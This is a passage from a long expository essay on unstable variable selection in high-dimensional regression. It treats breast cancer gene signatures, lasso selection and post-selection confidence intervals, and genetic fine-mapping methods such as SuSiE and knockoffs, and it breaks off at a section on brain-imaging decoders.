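The statistician Leo Breiman had described the general problem in 2001, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He called it the multiplicity of good models, or the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear model with five variables out of 30. There are 142,506 sets of five to choose from, and Breiman observed that many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Each suggests a different account of what matters, and the data give hardly any reason to prefer one of them. The lasso reports a single model from this crowd. (Later researchers responded by measuring a variable's importance over all the models that predict about equally well.)

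### The 70-gene signature and its rivals

Some women with early breast cancer later develop metastases, which are tumours elsewhere in the body. Doctors wanted to predict which women would, so they could decide who needed further treatment after surgery. Biologists also cared which genes a good predictor used, because they hoped those genes would point to the processes behind the disease and to targets for new drugs.

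The data came from microarrays, chips that measure how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. In 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues took tumours from 78 patients and ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with whether metastases appeared within five years. They built a predictor from the top 70 genes and tested it on 19 more patients. A follow-up study of 295 tumours confirmed that this 70-gene signature predicted survival.

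This method is simpler than the lasso. It scores each gene separately, so a gene is not left out because a correlated gene is already in the model. Even so, when other groups published signatures, the lists had very few genes in common. A list of 456 genes from one group shared 17 with a list of 231 from van 't Veer's group, and only two with a list from a third group.

Different patients, chips and methods of analysis could all have caused this. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled out these explanations by using only van 't Veer's data and method. They took 77 of the original 78 training patients and ranked 5,852 genes. They built one predictor from the top 70 genes, another from the genes ranked 71 to 140, and so on down the list. Seven of the lower groups, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top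 70. The team got similar results when they repeated the exercise with 1,000 random choices of training patients. At least one lower group did as well as the top 70 in more than 70% of cases, and on average four did.

The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of training patients. Ein-Dor and colleagues drew ten training sets of 77 patients from the 96 available. Any two of these sets share at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the team drew patients with replacement, which comes closer to taking a fresh sample each time, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

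They gave three reasons: many genes are correlated with survival, the differences between the correlations are small, and the correlations vary a lot from one group of patients to another. A test that allows for about 10% false positives among its selections found 1,234 of the 5,852 genes to be correlated with survival. With 77 patients, a gene's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the correlations of the significant genes mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.5. With so many genes in such a narrow range, this noise changes the ranking enough that even a gene ranked around 1,000th has some chance of reaching the top 70.

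Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked outside the top 70, including EZH2 at 92 and the oncogene NRAS at 260. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a gene's presence on a prognostic list does not necessarily reflect its importance in the disease, and that researchers looking for drug targets should search the full list of survival-related genes. They also suggested that breast cancer may consist of subgroups with different master genes. A master gene could be very important in its own subgroup but still not rank near the top in a mixed sample, however large the sample.

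In 2006 Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that several thousand patients would be needed before gene lists from two separate samples could be expected to share half of their genes. Later data broadly fit this estimate. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer data sets into one with 1,372 samples and developed gene signatures from subsets of it. The overlap between signatures rose linearly with the number of samples but had reached only 16.56% at 600. The predictions converged at much smaller sample sizes. With 300 samples, signatures with few genes in common agreed on 94.61% of predicted outcomes.

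### Random genes and proliferation

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) investigated why so many genes, with such different functions, are related to survival. They tested sets of genes with no obvious connection to breast cancer. One set reflected how laughing after a meal affects blood cells. Another distinguished skin cells from different parts of the body, and a third came from the brains of mice that other mice had defeated. For each set, they computed one score per patient, used it to split 295 Dutch patients into two halves, and compared how long the patients in each half lived. Survival differed significantly between the halves for all three sets.

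They then generated random sets of genes, matched in size to 1,890 sets from a public database. Of these random sets, 77% were significantly associated with survival (p < 0.05), compared with the roughly 5% expected if random genes had no relation to survival. Larger sets did better, presumably because averaging over many genes reduces the noise in each one, and more than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes were significant. Venet and colleagues also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the signatures were not significantly better than random, and 11 were worse than the median random set.

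The likely explanation is proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, which doctors have used for decades to predict the course of breast cancer. The team measured it with an index, the median activity of 131 genes. These were the 1% of genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA before a cell divides, across 36 normal tissues. Adjusting the tumour data for the index removed most of the association between the signatures and survival. The more closely a signature followed the index, the better it separated patients by survival, and this relationship accounted for 90% of the differences in how well the signatures did so.

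Most single genes in these data are therefore proxies for proliferation. Venet and colleagues compare them to television sets, which are more common in countries with longer life expectancy because both depend on national wealth. Researchers had tried to avoid this problem by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. That cannot work here, because 58% of all the genes on the chip are correlated with the proliferation index. As with other omitted variables, when the genes known to reflect proliferation are removed from the model, the remaining ones carry its effect.

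The same objection applies to a more recent attempt. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* checks its 147 prognostic gene pairs against the proliferation index and finds that only one contains a gene from the index. But a pair can correlate strongly with proliferation without containing any of those genes. Adjusting for the index would be a more convincing check.

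*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a signature of its own, makes three objections to the comparison with random genes. The first is that the three unrelated sets separated the patients only weakly, with death rates in the two halves differing by factors of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. This is fair, since the median factor for the published signatures in the same patients was 3.8. The second is that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction, whereas a biological signature predicts a particular one. Counting only one direction would halve the number of random successes, but it would also halve the 5% expected by chance, so random sets would still succeed about 15 times as often as chance predicts.

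Its remaining objection is that the three sets were tested on only one group of patients, and that a signature without a biological basis would fail in others. As support, it reports signatures that a computer had optimised on one group and that were useless elsewhere. Those signatures failed because the computer had fitted them to noise. A random set of genes isn't fitted to any patient data, and if it works because it reflects proliferation, it should work in other patients too. Venet and colleagues did repeat the broader analysis on a second group of about 380 patients. In that group, 52% of the 1,890 database sets were significantly associated with overall survival, and only 29% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

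Testing on several groups of patients may rule out more random signatures in other cancers than in breast cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes more than five million random signatures, of which 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients and none in a fourth. These figures are not directly comparable with those for breast cancer, because the procedure was different and the standard was stricter, but they suggest that random genes predict survival so easily in breast cancer partly because of the disease itself.

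Another response is to build on the finding. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* starts from 48,000 random signatures and looks for informative genes within the significant ones. Random signatures do carry information, since they can predict outcomes, but if most of it concerns proliferation, a gene found this way could easily be one more proxy for it.

Venet and colleagues say their results have no bearing on whether the signatures are clinically useful, since a marker can be accurate without revealing anything about how the disease progresses. A doctor can use a proxy for proliferation to predict survival, as long as it remains a good proxy in new patients. But the fact that a set of genes predicts survival does not show that a mechanism linked to those genes drives human breast cancer. Venet and colleagues likewise stress that they have not shown that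 proliferation itself drives the disease.

### Whether a better selection method helps

Van 't Veer's ranking was a crude way to choose genes, so a more refined method might have found a more reproducible list. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) tested this on four breast cancer data sets in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*. They ran each of eight methods, including the lasso and the elastic net, once on the full training data and once with each of three schemes for combining results from many resamples. Each of these 32 procedures chose 100 genes, which the team used to build predictors of metastatic relapse.

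Accuracy hardly depended on the selection procedure. No procedure was significantly better than choosing 100 genes at random, although the lasso, the elastic net and the t-test were more accurate on average. The t-test scores each gene separately by how much its activity differs between patients with good and bad outcomes. Random choice fell further behind with shorter lists, so careful selection matters more when the formula can use only a few genes.

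The methods differed more in stability than in accuracy. When Haury and colleagues selected genes from two groups with no patients in common, the t-test gave lists with more overlap than the lasso did. They did not find the lasso's result surprising, because it avoids redundant genes, as do most methods that consider genes jointly, and many genes in these data are redundant. The t-test tends to list all of the redundant genes each time, whereas the lasso keeps only a few, which makes its formula short but also makes its list vary with the sample.

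The elastic net and stability selection, which keeps the variables that recur across many subsamples, were designed to fix this instability, but neither was significantly more stable than the lasso. Gene lists from two separate halves of one data set overlapped about as little as lists from different data sets, so differences between hospitals and laboratories cannot be the main reason the published signatures disagree. The main reason is that there are thousands of genes and few patients.

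Some researchers had hoped that lists with different genes would at least point to the same biological functions. Haury and colleagues checked this by finding the ten functions most over-represented in each list. These functions also changed from sample to sample. Among the procedures without resampling, only those that score genes one at a time did better than random lists. This is consistent with the evidence about proliferation, because a factor that affects more than half of all genes need not make any particular function over-represented in a list of 100.

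A stable list of genes can also be meaningless. Two of the methods were more stable than random choice but less accurate. The team found that these methods chose genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of what happened to the patients. A similar doubt applies to *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (2026), which reports perfectly consistent rankings in breast cancer data from a method that picks the genes with the most variable activity. Such a method doesn't normally use patient outcomes, so its consistency is not evidence that the genes are related to survival.

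### Four genes out of seventy

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) tested the lasso on the 70-gene signature in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*. They had data on 144 patients, of whom 48 developed metastases or died, and used the 70 genes as candidate variables to model the time until one of these events. The standard model for such data is the Cox model, in which a weighted sum of the variables raises or lowers a patient's risk at every moment. If a gene has a coefficient of 0.58, one standard deviation more activity multiplies the risk by e^0.58, or about 1.8.

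With the penalty set by cross-validation, the lasso selected four of the signature's 70 genes: PRC1, IGFBP5.1, ZNF533 and QSCN6L1. To test how well the data supported this selection, Schemet and colleagues refitted the model with only these four genes and no penalty, and used it to simulate 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients. They then ran the lasso on each set, with all 70 genes and the same penalty.

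The outcomes in these simulations depend only on the four genes, so those four are the right answer. The lasso returned exactly those four in only three of the 500 data sets (0.6%), and never did so when the team also repeated the cross-validation each time.

An exact match is a strict standard, since one additional gene is enough to miss it and the lasso selected 5.9 genes on average. Partial agreement was also modest, with an average of about a third of the genes on the old and new lists combined appearing on both. The lasso selected PRC1 again in 78.4% of the simulations and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%.

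Some of the new genes were probably substitutes for the original ones. IGFBP5 has an absolute correlation of 0.978 with IGFBP5.1, and judging by the names they may be two measurements of the same gene. PRC1 has correlations of 0.830 with NUSAP1 and 0.818 with CENPA, which both entered repeatedly. QSCN6L1 has a correlation of 0.625 with CDCA7, another new gene. Schemet and colleagues call substitution a plausible explanation for some of the changes, but the correlations alone can't confirm it.

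The housing data should have given much steadier lists than the cancer data. Each of the ten groups had about 35 homes per variable, while the cancer data have two patients, and fewer than one death or metastasis, per gene. Other things being equal, 36 times as many observations make standard errors six times smaller. In the earlier example with two variables correlated at 0.99, the lasso kept both almost every time once the sample was ten times larger.

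But the housing lists did not stabilize, and a likely reason is that cross-validation chooses a lighter penalty when there are more data. The lasso can then select weaker variables, and among 150 variables with effects of all sizes, some will always be close to the threshold for selection. Further simulations by Schemet and colleagues show this even without correlation. With 50 uncorrelated candidates, of which four had real effects, the lasso selected an average of 6.4 irrelevant variables in samples of 75 patients and 11.1 in samples of 600. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already found that a penalty chosen for prediction need not produce a correct list of variables.

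The instability in the house-price data may therefore come mostly from weak variables entering and leaving the model, which would matter little to someone interested in the main influences on price. But in the cancer data, even PRC1, which has the largest coefficient of the four genes, dropped out of the model in more than a fifth of the simulations.

### Confidence intervals after selection

Researchers often select variables with the lasso, refit an ordinary model with only those variables, and report the software's confidence intervals. A 90% interval should contain the true coefficient in 90% of samples. This holds if the analyst chose the variables before seeing the data, but generally not if the analyst used the same data to choose them.

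A variable with no effect shows why. Its estimated coefficient varies around zero from sample to sample, and an ordinary 90% interval excludes zero when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors away, which happens in 10% of samples. If the variable enters the model only when its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, it enters in about 32% of samples, including all of the 10% in which the interval is wrong. An interval is reported only when the variable enters, so 10 out of 32 reported intervals are wrong, or nearly a third. The interval has the right width for a variable chosen in advance, but selection keeps only the samples in which chance made the variable look important.

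Schemet and colleagues simulated 32 settings with 75 to 600 patients, 10 to 50 candidate variables and known true effects. Ordinary 90% confidence intervals computed after lasso selection contained the true coefficient only 68% of the time on average, and coverage was below 80% in 29 of the settings. Omitted-variable bias was not the main cause. Average coverage changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point when the team checked each interval against the coefficient the variable would have in the selected model instead of the full one. The lasso rarely missed a real effect, but it usually added irrelevant variables, nearly six per data set.

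Repeating the selection within the simulations gives a more honest interval, because the spread of the results then includes the samples in which the lasso makes a different choice. This raised average coverage to 87%, or 89% when the team repeated the cross-validation as well, with intervals about a quarter and two fifths wider than the ordinary ones. For the four genes, the intervals with selection repeated at the original penalty compare with the ordinary ones as follows:

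| Gene | Coefficient | Ordinary 90% interval | 90% interval with selection repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC1 | 0.58 | 0.27 to 0.89 | 0.13 to 1.03 |
| IGFBP5.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 to 0.52 | −0.09 to 0.72 |
| ZNF533 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.01 | −0.64 to 0.07 |
| QSCN6L1 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 | −0.03 to 0.43 |

Three of the genes have an effect clearly different from zero according to the ordinary intervals, but only PRC1 has one once the intervals allow for selection. The change for IGFBP5.1 is probably due largely to IGFBP5, since the lasso can use either and the coefficient of the one it drops counts as zero.

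The method slightly narrowed the interval for QSCN6L1, in the last row, even though the lasso reselected that gene least often. Simulations that left the gene out all count as zeros, which are identical and close to its small coefficient. Schemet and colleagues do not claim that their intervals are valid in general. There may be no complete solution. Mullainathan and Spiess cite theorems by Leeb and Pötscher showing that, under certain conditions, no method can reliably estimate the distribution of coefficients after the data have determined which variables are selected.

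The interval for PRC1 excludes zero with or without repeated selection. This is some evidence that PRC1 really is associated with the outcome in these patients, but it does not show that PRC1 causes metastasis. PRC1 and its two close correlates, NUSAP1 and CENPA, all take part in cell division, so the coefficient may mainly reflect how fast a tumour was growing. Any of the three might work nearly as well for prediction, but a company looking for a drug target would need experiments to find out which, if any, affects the course of the disease.

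## Genetic fine-mapping: reporting a group of candidates in place of one variable

Geneticists face a more severe form of the problem with the breast cancer gene lists. When the data cannot separate several correlated variables, some now report a group of candidates with a probability attached, instead of a single variable.

To find the genetic causes of a trait such as cholesterol level, geneticists compare many people's DNA at the places where it differs, called variants. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium. A variant that raises cholesterol therefore makes its neighbours appear to raise it too. Fine-mapping is the search for the variant responsible. According to Li and Zhou (2025), in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants*, almost all fine-mapping methods are regressions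 with many variants as inputs.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) observe in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* that a typical study has many pairs of variants with a correlation above 0.99, and some with a correlation of exactly 1. A sparse regression may therefore easily select a variant that is correlated with the causal one instead of the causal one itself. This does no harm if the aim is to predict cholesterol, but a laboratory that edits the selected variant in living cells could spend months on the wrong one.

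### Two pairs of identical variables

Wang and colleagues start with a simple example in which variables 1 and 2 are identical, variables 3 and 4 are identical, and there are no other correlations. Only variables 1 and 4 affect the outcome. No amount of data can distinguish 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. But with enough data, an analyst can be confident that at least one variable in each pair has an effect, and should report both pairs rather than pick one variable from each.

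Most methods don't produce that report. The elastic net gives all four variables non-zero coefficients, which a reader could mistake for four effects. Selective inference, which adjusts p-values to account for using the same data to choose the variables, can mislead more. It may start from a model with variables 2 and 3, both wrong, and give them highly significant p-values because their coefficients within that model are easy to estimate.

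Bayesian regression comes closer. It gives every combination of variables a prior probability and updates it with the data. In the toy case, it ends with about 25% on each of four combinations: 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. That contains the right answer, but with thousands of variants the list would be too long to read. Software therefore usually reports a posterior inclusion probability for each variable, which is the total probability of all the combinations that include it. Here this is 50% for each of the four variables, which doesn't show that 1 and 2 are alternatives to each other, or that 3 and 4 are. All four would also be 50% if the data supported "either both 1 and 2, or both 3 and 4".

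### How SuSiE computes a credible set

Wang and colleagues propose a method called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", which reports credible sets. A 95% credible set is a group of variables that has at least a 95% probability of containing at least one variable with a non-zero effect. The toy case has two credible sets, one with variables 1 and 2 and the other with variables 3 and 4.

The calculation is easy if exactly one variable has an effect. SuSiE regresses the outcome on each variable separately and works out how much more probable the data are if that variable has the effect than if none does. It multiplies each result by the variable's prior probability, normally the same for all, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Then it adds variables to the set, most probable first, until their probabilities add up to more than 0.95. If the four highest probabilities are 0.48, 0.30,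 0.15 and 0.04, the first three total only 0.93, so the set has four members.

To handle several effects, the analyst chooses a maximum number of effects, say ten. SuSiE estimates each effect in turn by subtracting the estimated contributions of all the others from the outcome and running the single-effect calculation on what is left. It repeats this cycle until the estimates barely change. It never has to choose between variables 1 and 2, because it gives each of them half of the first effect and subtracts the average when estimating the other effects.

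The repetition matters because the first pass can be wrong. In one simulation with 1,000 variants, two of which affected the outcome, the variant most strongly associated with the outcome had no effect on it. This variant was moderately correlated with both of the variants that did, much like the irrelevant variable x₃ that entered Zhao and Yu's lasso first. After one pass, SuSiE's credible set contained the irrelevant variant and neither of the two that affected the outcome. After ten passes, there were two credible sets, with 3 and 37 variants. Each contained a variant that affected the outcome, and neither contained the irrelevant one.

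If the analyst allows for more effects than the data support, SuSiE spreads the extra effects over many unrelated variables. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any set in which two variables have an absolute correlation below 0.5. That threshold is arbitrary, but in practice the smallest absolute correlation in most sets was either above 0.95 or below 0.05.

SuSiE can also miss effects that cancel. Wang and colleagues show this on a different problem, where the goal is to find when the average of a series jumps. In their example, the average jumps and soon jumps back. Adding either jump alone makes the fit worse, so the algorithm, starting from no jumps, reports none. When they started it from the correct answer, it kept both jumps and reached a better value of the quantity it was maximising. The model could therefore represent both jumps, but the step-by-step search failed to find them.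 The search also performed poorly when 200 of 1,000 variables had effects.

### What the 95% means

The 95% is a probability given the data, the model and the priors. It does not guarantee that 95% of reported sets are right, since every set would be wrong if no variant had any effect.

Wang and colleagues therefore counted. They took the real DNA of 574 people around 150 genes, with 1,000 variants for each gene, and simulated outcomes in which between one and five variants had an effect. Together these variants explained from 5% to 40% of the outcome's variance. The results for 6,000 simulated data sets were:

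| Variants with an effect | 95% sets that contain a real effect | Real effects that appear in some set | Median size of a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6 |
| 4 | 92% | 45% | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 7 |

The sets contain a variant with a real effect about as often as their stated probability implies, and they are small enough for a laboratory to test every member. But with five effects, nearly two thirds of the real ones are in no set, presumably because five variants share the variance that one explained alone in the first row. Wang and colleagues warn that a variant outside every set may still have an effect, so a variant's absence from SuSiE's sets should be interpreted as cautiously as a zero coefficient from the lasso.

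An older method for reporting groups arranges the variables in a tree of nested clusters and tests the clusters from the top down. With five effects, its clusters had a median size of 54 variants, against 7 for SuSiE, partly because it can only report clusters that are in the tree. If the tree joins variables 2 and 3 first, the method cannot report "1 or 2" and has to report "1, 2 or 3" instead.

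On real data the sets vary widely in size. Wang and colleagues looked for variants that affect how cells cut and join RNA, using cells from 87 Yoruba people and 77,345 separate measurements. They found 2,652 credible sets with a median of 7 variants, and 457 of the sets contained only one variant.

### When the probabilities are too high

These simulations had at most ten real effects near any gene and none elsewhere, which may not be true of real traits. SuSiE also came to be used in very large studies, partly because Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, adapted it to work from published summary statistics without individuals' DNA data.

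Researchers can test SuSiE's probabilities on real data by checking whether its confident findings hold in a larger sample. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, did this for ten traits in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They ran SuSiE on 100,000 people, noted every variant with an inclusion probability above 90%, and then ran it on the full 366,194. If the probabilities were right, about 1.8% of these variants should have been false positives, but 15% fell below a probability of 10% in the full data. For FINEMAP, another widely used Bayesian program, the corresponding figures were 2.0% and 12%.

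The variants that dropped out lay in functionally important stretches of DNA less often than those that remained, which suggests that many of them were false findings. Any one of them could still be real, since the second analysis could be wrong.

The likely cause is that SuSiE and FINEMAP assume sparsity, meaning that only a few variants in a region have effects. Cui and colleagues simulated traits in which many small effects supplied 75% of the genetic contribution. Among variants assigned a probability of at least 90%, only about 80% had any effect, even a small one, while the probabilities implied that 97% would. Poor data quality and an unrealistic assumption about the sizes of the large effects did not produce such a gap in their simulations.

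Their remedy, SuSiE-inf, assumes that every variant has a tiny effect and looks for the few that also have a large one. On the UK Biobank traits, it reduced the failure rate substantially, though not to the level of an ideal simulation, and produced 42% fewer credible sets. The SuSiE software now includes it, and Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf* demonstrates it on simulated data with large, moderate and small effects.

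Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of trait in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* and found that SuSiE and FINEMAP were overconfident in all three. SuSiE-inf did reasonably well on two, but its probabilities were unreliable on the third, in which the causes were mostly common variants with many correlated neighbours. Their method, SBayesRC, was well calibrated on all three. It analyses the whole genome at once, estimates from the data how large effects tend to be, and uses biological information about each variant.

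Wu and colleagues give a real example from FTO, a gene region linked to body weight, where laboratory work had already identified a causal variant. Both SuSiE-inf and SBayesRC reported a credible set of five variants that included it. The five are almost copies of one another, with squared correlations of at least 0.997. SuSiE-inf ranked a different variant first, so a reader who took only its top variant would have missed the causal one, even though the set contained it. SBayesRC ranked the causal variant first, with a probability of 47%. Wu and colleagues think this is because that piece of DNA has stayed the same across many species. If so, SBayesRC told the variants apart using information from outside the regression.

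### Other remedies on the same two variables

The many other remedies that statisticians have proposed for correlated variables mostly estimate different things, though they are often presented as competitors. Suppose, for example, that x₁ has an effect of 0.9 and x₂ has none, but their correlation is 0.999, as it might be for two neighbouring variants. There are 100 observations, the residual variance is 0.23 and λ = 0.1. The standard error of each least-squares coefficient is about 1.07, which is larger than the effect, while the standard error of their sum is about 0.05.

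The lasso selects only x₁ in about 52% of samples, both variables in 27%, and only x₂, which has no effect, in 21%.

**Elastic net.** With a ridge penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared coefficients on top of the lasso's, both coefficients come out close to 0.38 in nearly every sample. They would be almost the same if x₂ were the cause and x₁ did nothing. The result is steady and shows that the two belong together, but it contains no hint that one of them may be irrelevant. (For exact duplicates the coefficients should be equal. Wang and colleagues point out that common software can still return quite different ones, because it stops before it has fully converged.)

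**Stability selection** runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in most of them, for instance in 90%. This removes variables that were selected by luck. But the more near-duplicates an important variable has, the more likely the method is to miss it, because the lasso may select a different one in each half. In the example, x₁ reaches 90% in 31% of data sets, x₂ in 9%, and neither in about 60%. With ten near-duplicates, if the lasso picks one of them each time, each is selected in about a tenth of the halves and none is kept.

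The knockoff filter limits the share of false discoveries among the selected variables. The analyst adds a fake copy of every variable, built without looking at the outcome so that it has the same correlations with the other variables as the original. The fakes have no effect of their own, so an irrelevant variable is equally likely to rank above or below its fake in importance. The number of fakes that rank above their originals therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables rank above their fakes by chance. The filter then selects as many variables as the chosen limit allows.

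Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès, who published the method in 2015, tried it on drug resistance in HIV. Their variables were mutations in the virus, the outcome was its resistance to a particular drug in laboratory tests, and the limit on false discoveries was 20%. The results could be checked, which is unusual, because researchers had separately listed the mutations that are more common in patients who have taken that class of drug. Barber and Candès compared positions in the viral protein rather than exact mutations, since different mutations at one position often have similar effects, so each unit they checked was a small group of mutations.

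The original knockoff filter works poorly with near-duplicates. The fake copy of x₁ must have a correlation of 0.999 with x₂, as x₁ does, so its correlation with x₁ must be at least 0.996. The lasso can hardly distinguish the copy from the original, and the filter usually selects nothing. Wang and colleagues make the same point about limiting false discoveries one variable at a time. A later version tests groups of variants at several levels of detail, but its groups are typically larger than SuSiE's. However, Cui and colleagues note that knockoffs need weaker assumptions about how many variants have effects. SuSiE's problems came from its assumption about that number.

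The debiased lasso gives confidence intervals for single coefficients. It corrects the coefficient of x₁ by measuring how the lasso's residual is related to the part of x₁ that cannot be predicted from the other variables. With only two variables the correction can be exact, and the result is then the least-squares estimate. The 90% intervals are on average 0.9 ± 1.8 for x₁ and 0 ± 1.8 for x₂. Their width correctly reflects how little the data reveal about each variable, but someone who reads them one at a time may conclude that neither variable matters. An interval for the sum of the two coefficients would be about 0.9 ± 0.08.

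In a typical sample, SuSiE gives x₁ a probability of about 59% and x₂ about 41%. Its 95% credible set contains both in more than 99% of samples. With 2,000 observations, the set would contain only x₁ in about 86% of samples.

| Method | What it estimates or controls | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | One sparse formula that predicts well | x₁ alone 52%, both 27%, x₂ alone 21% |
| Elastic net | A formula that keeps correlated variables together | Both, with about 0.38 each |
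| Stability selection | How often each variable is selected | Neither 60%, x₁ 31%, x₂ 9% |
| Knockoffs | The share of false discoveries | Usually neither |
| Debiased lasso | A range for each coefficient | 0.9 ± 1.8 and 0 ± 1.8 |
| SuSiE | Groups that each contain an effect | "x₁ or x₂" in over 99% |

Each of these methods is working as designed. Readers go wrong when they interpret one method's output as if it came from another, for example by treating the elastic net's two coefficients as two separate effects.

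### The whole group or one representative

Researchers who design new versions of the lasso disagree about which variables to select from a correlated group. Some methods, such as the elastic net, keep all the useful ones, while others keep one representative and drop the rest.

Takada, Suzuki and Fujisawa (2018), in *Independently Interpretable Lasso*, defend selecting one representative from a group of correlated variables because it makes the model easier to interpret. They want each coefficient to have its own meaning, which Lipton calls decomposability, and they think this requires the selected variables to be uncorrelated. Their example has two uncorrelated variables, X₁ and X₂, and a third that combines them, X₃ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2. The formulas 2X₁ + X₂ and X₁ + √2 X₃ always give the same predictions. The lasso selects the second because its coefficients add up to 2.41 rather than 3. Takada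 and colleagues prefer the first because a reader can consider X₁ and X₂ separately.

The method adds a penalty for every pair of selected variables. The penalty grows with the product of the sizes of the two coefficients and with |r|/(1 − |r|), where r is the correlation between the variables. This factor is 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 999 at a correlation of 0.999, so near-duplicates are almost never selected together. In a simulation with ten groups of ten variables, each group contained one real effect, so the correct number of variables to select was ten. The method selected 13.5 on average, and the lasso selected 34.1. The method also had the lowest classification error, or tied for the lowest, on nine of ten gene-activity data sets.

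This is a persuasive account of how to write a readable formula, but a much weaker way to find out which variables matter. The simulation had exactly one real effect in each correlated group, which is the situation the penalty favours. If two variables in a group had mattered, the method would have tended to drop one. The example with X₃ has the same weakness, because the two formulas predict identically and the data therefore contain no evidence for one over the other. If X₁ and X₃ were the real causes, the method would still return X₁ and X₂, with coefficients that were easy to interpret but wrong. In the earlier example with x₁ and x₂, a strong enough penalty on pairs would make the method select x₁ alone in about 66% of samples and x₂ alone in the other 34%.

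The Stable Lasso of Nouraie and colleagues also keeps one representative, but is designed to keep the same one every time. It first ranks the variables with a form of ridge regression. The top variable gets no penalty, the second gets half the usual penalty, the third two thirds, and the tenth nine tenths. They tried it on 60 mice, with the activity of 22,575 genes as the variables and a measurement of one enzyme as the outcome. On a scale where 1 means that every subsample gives the same selection, the ordinary lasso reached at most 0.054, while the Stable Lasso reached 0.85.

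That is less impressive than it sounds, because Nouraie and colleagues compute the ranking once, from all 60 mice, and use it in every subsample. The selections in every subsample therefore depend on the complete data, and the score doesn't show what would happen with 60 new mice. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the Stable Lasso would select only its top-ranked variable in practically every subsample, so its stability would be almost perfect. But the ranking puts x₂ first in about 34% of data sets, and in those the Stable Lasso would consistently select the wrong variable.

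Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that almost any fixed, unequal set of penalties makes selection more stable, and that a bad set can stabilise the choice of irrelevant variables. In their main simulation, one competitor was more stable than their own method, the Stable Lasso, but very poor at finding the right variables. The Stable Lasso was the most accurate of the lasso variants in that comparison, which suggests that the ranking carries useful information and is a better argument for the method than its stability.

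Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, argue against choosing one of the two families for all correlated variables. In their view, one variable is enough when the variables are interchangeable, but both should stay when they are correlated only because of how the data were assembled. For example, disease severity and use of a new drug may be correlated because a hospital that treats severe cases also uses the drug more often. Their method splits the observations into clusters, runs the lasso in each, and keeps both correlated variables if they are selected together in enough clusters. The distinction is useful, but the lasso's choices are noisier because each cluster has fewer observations than the full dataset. The method also cannot identify causes, since two neighbouring variants may predict cholesterol equally well in every cluster although only one affects it.

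Whether to report one variable or a group depends on how the result will be used. A doctor filling in a form wants one representative, preferably the cheapest to measure. A laboratory about to run experiments wants the group, and needs to know that the group should be read as "at least one of these", not "all of these". Among the methods compared here, only SuSiE reports groups with that explicit meaning, though the probability it attaches to each group depends on its assumptions.

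### Causes and variables outside the data

Even a perfectly calibrated credible set describes non-zero coefficients in a regression, which are not necessarily causal effects. Genetics is a favourable case for a causal interpretation, because high cholesterol cannot change the DNA a person inherited, whereas cancer can change gene activity in a tumour. But people with different ancestry differ in their variants and often in diet and surroundings, so a variant can be associated with a trait that it does not affect. Cui and colleagues also simulated this problem. When they analysed the data with ordinary least squares and did not fully correct for ancestry, the probabilities were again too high, and SuSiE-inf did worse than plain SuSiE. The problem did not appear when they used a method that accounts for relatedness between people.

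None of the remedies can identify a variable that nobody measured. In fine-mapping, how much this matters depends on which data are missing. In Cui and colleagues' simulations, removing some causal variants during routine quality checks did not make the probabilities unreliable. *FINEMAP-miss*, which deals with analyses that pool several studies, reports that FINEMAP is severely overconfident when some of the studies lack some of the variants.

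If x₁ were missing from the example, x₂ would carry almost all of x₁'s effect, with a coefficient close to 0.9. SuSiE would give x₂ a probability of nearly 100% and report a credible set containing only x₂. This answer would be false, though it would look more precise than "x₁ or x₂".

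## Brain imaging: non-zero weights on variables unrelated to the outcome

When a regression on genetic data selects the wrong variant, that variant is usually still correlated with the trait. But a linear model can also give a large coefficient to a variable unrelated to the outcome, even with unlimited data and no missing variables. Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they began mapping coefficients, which they call weights.

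### How a decoder combines sensors

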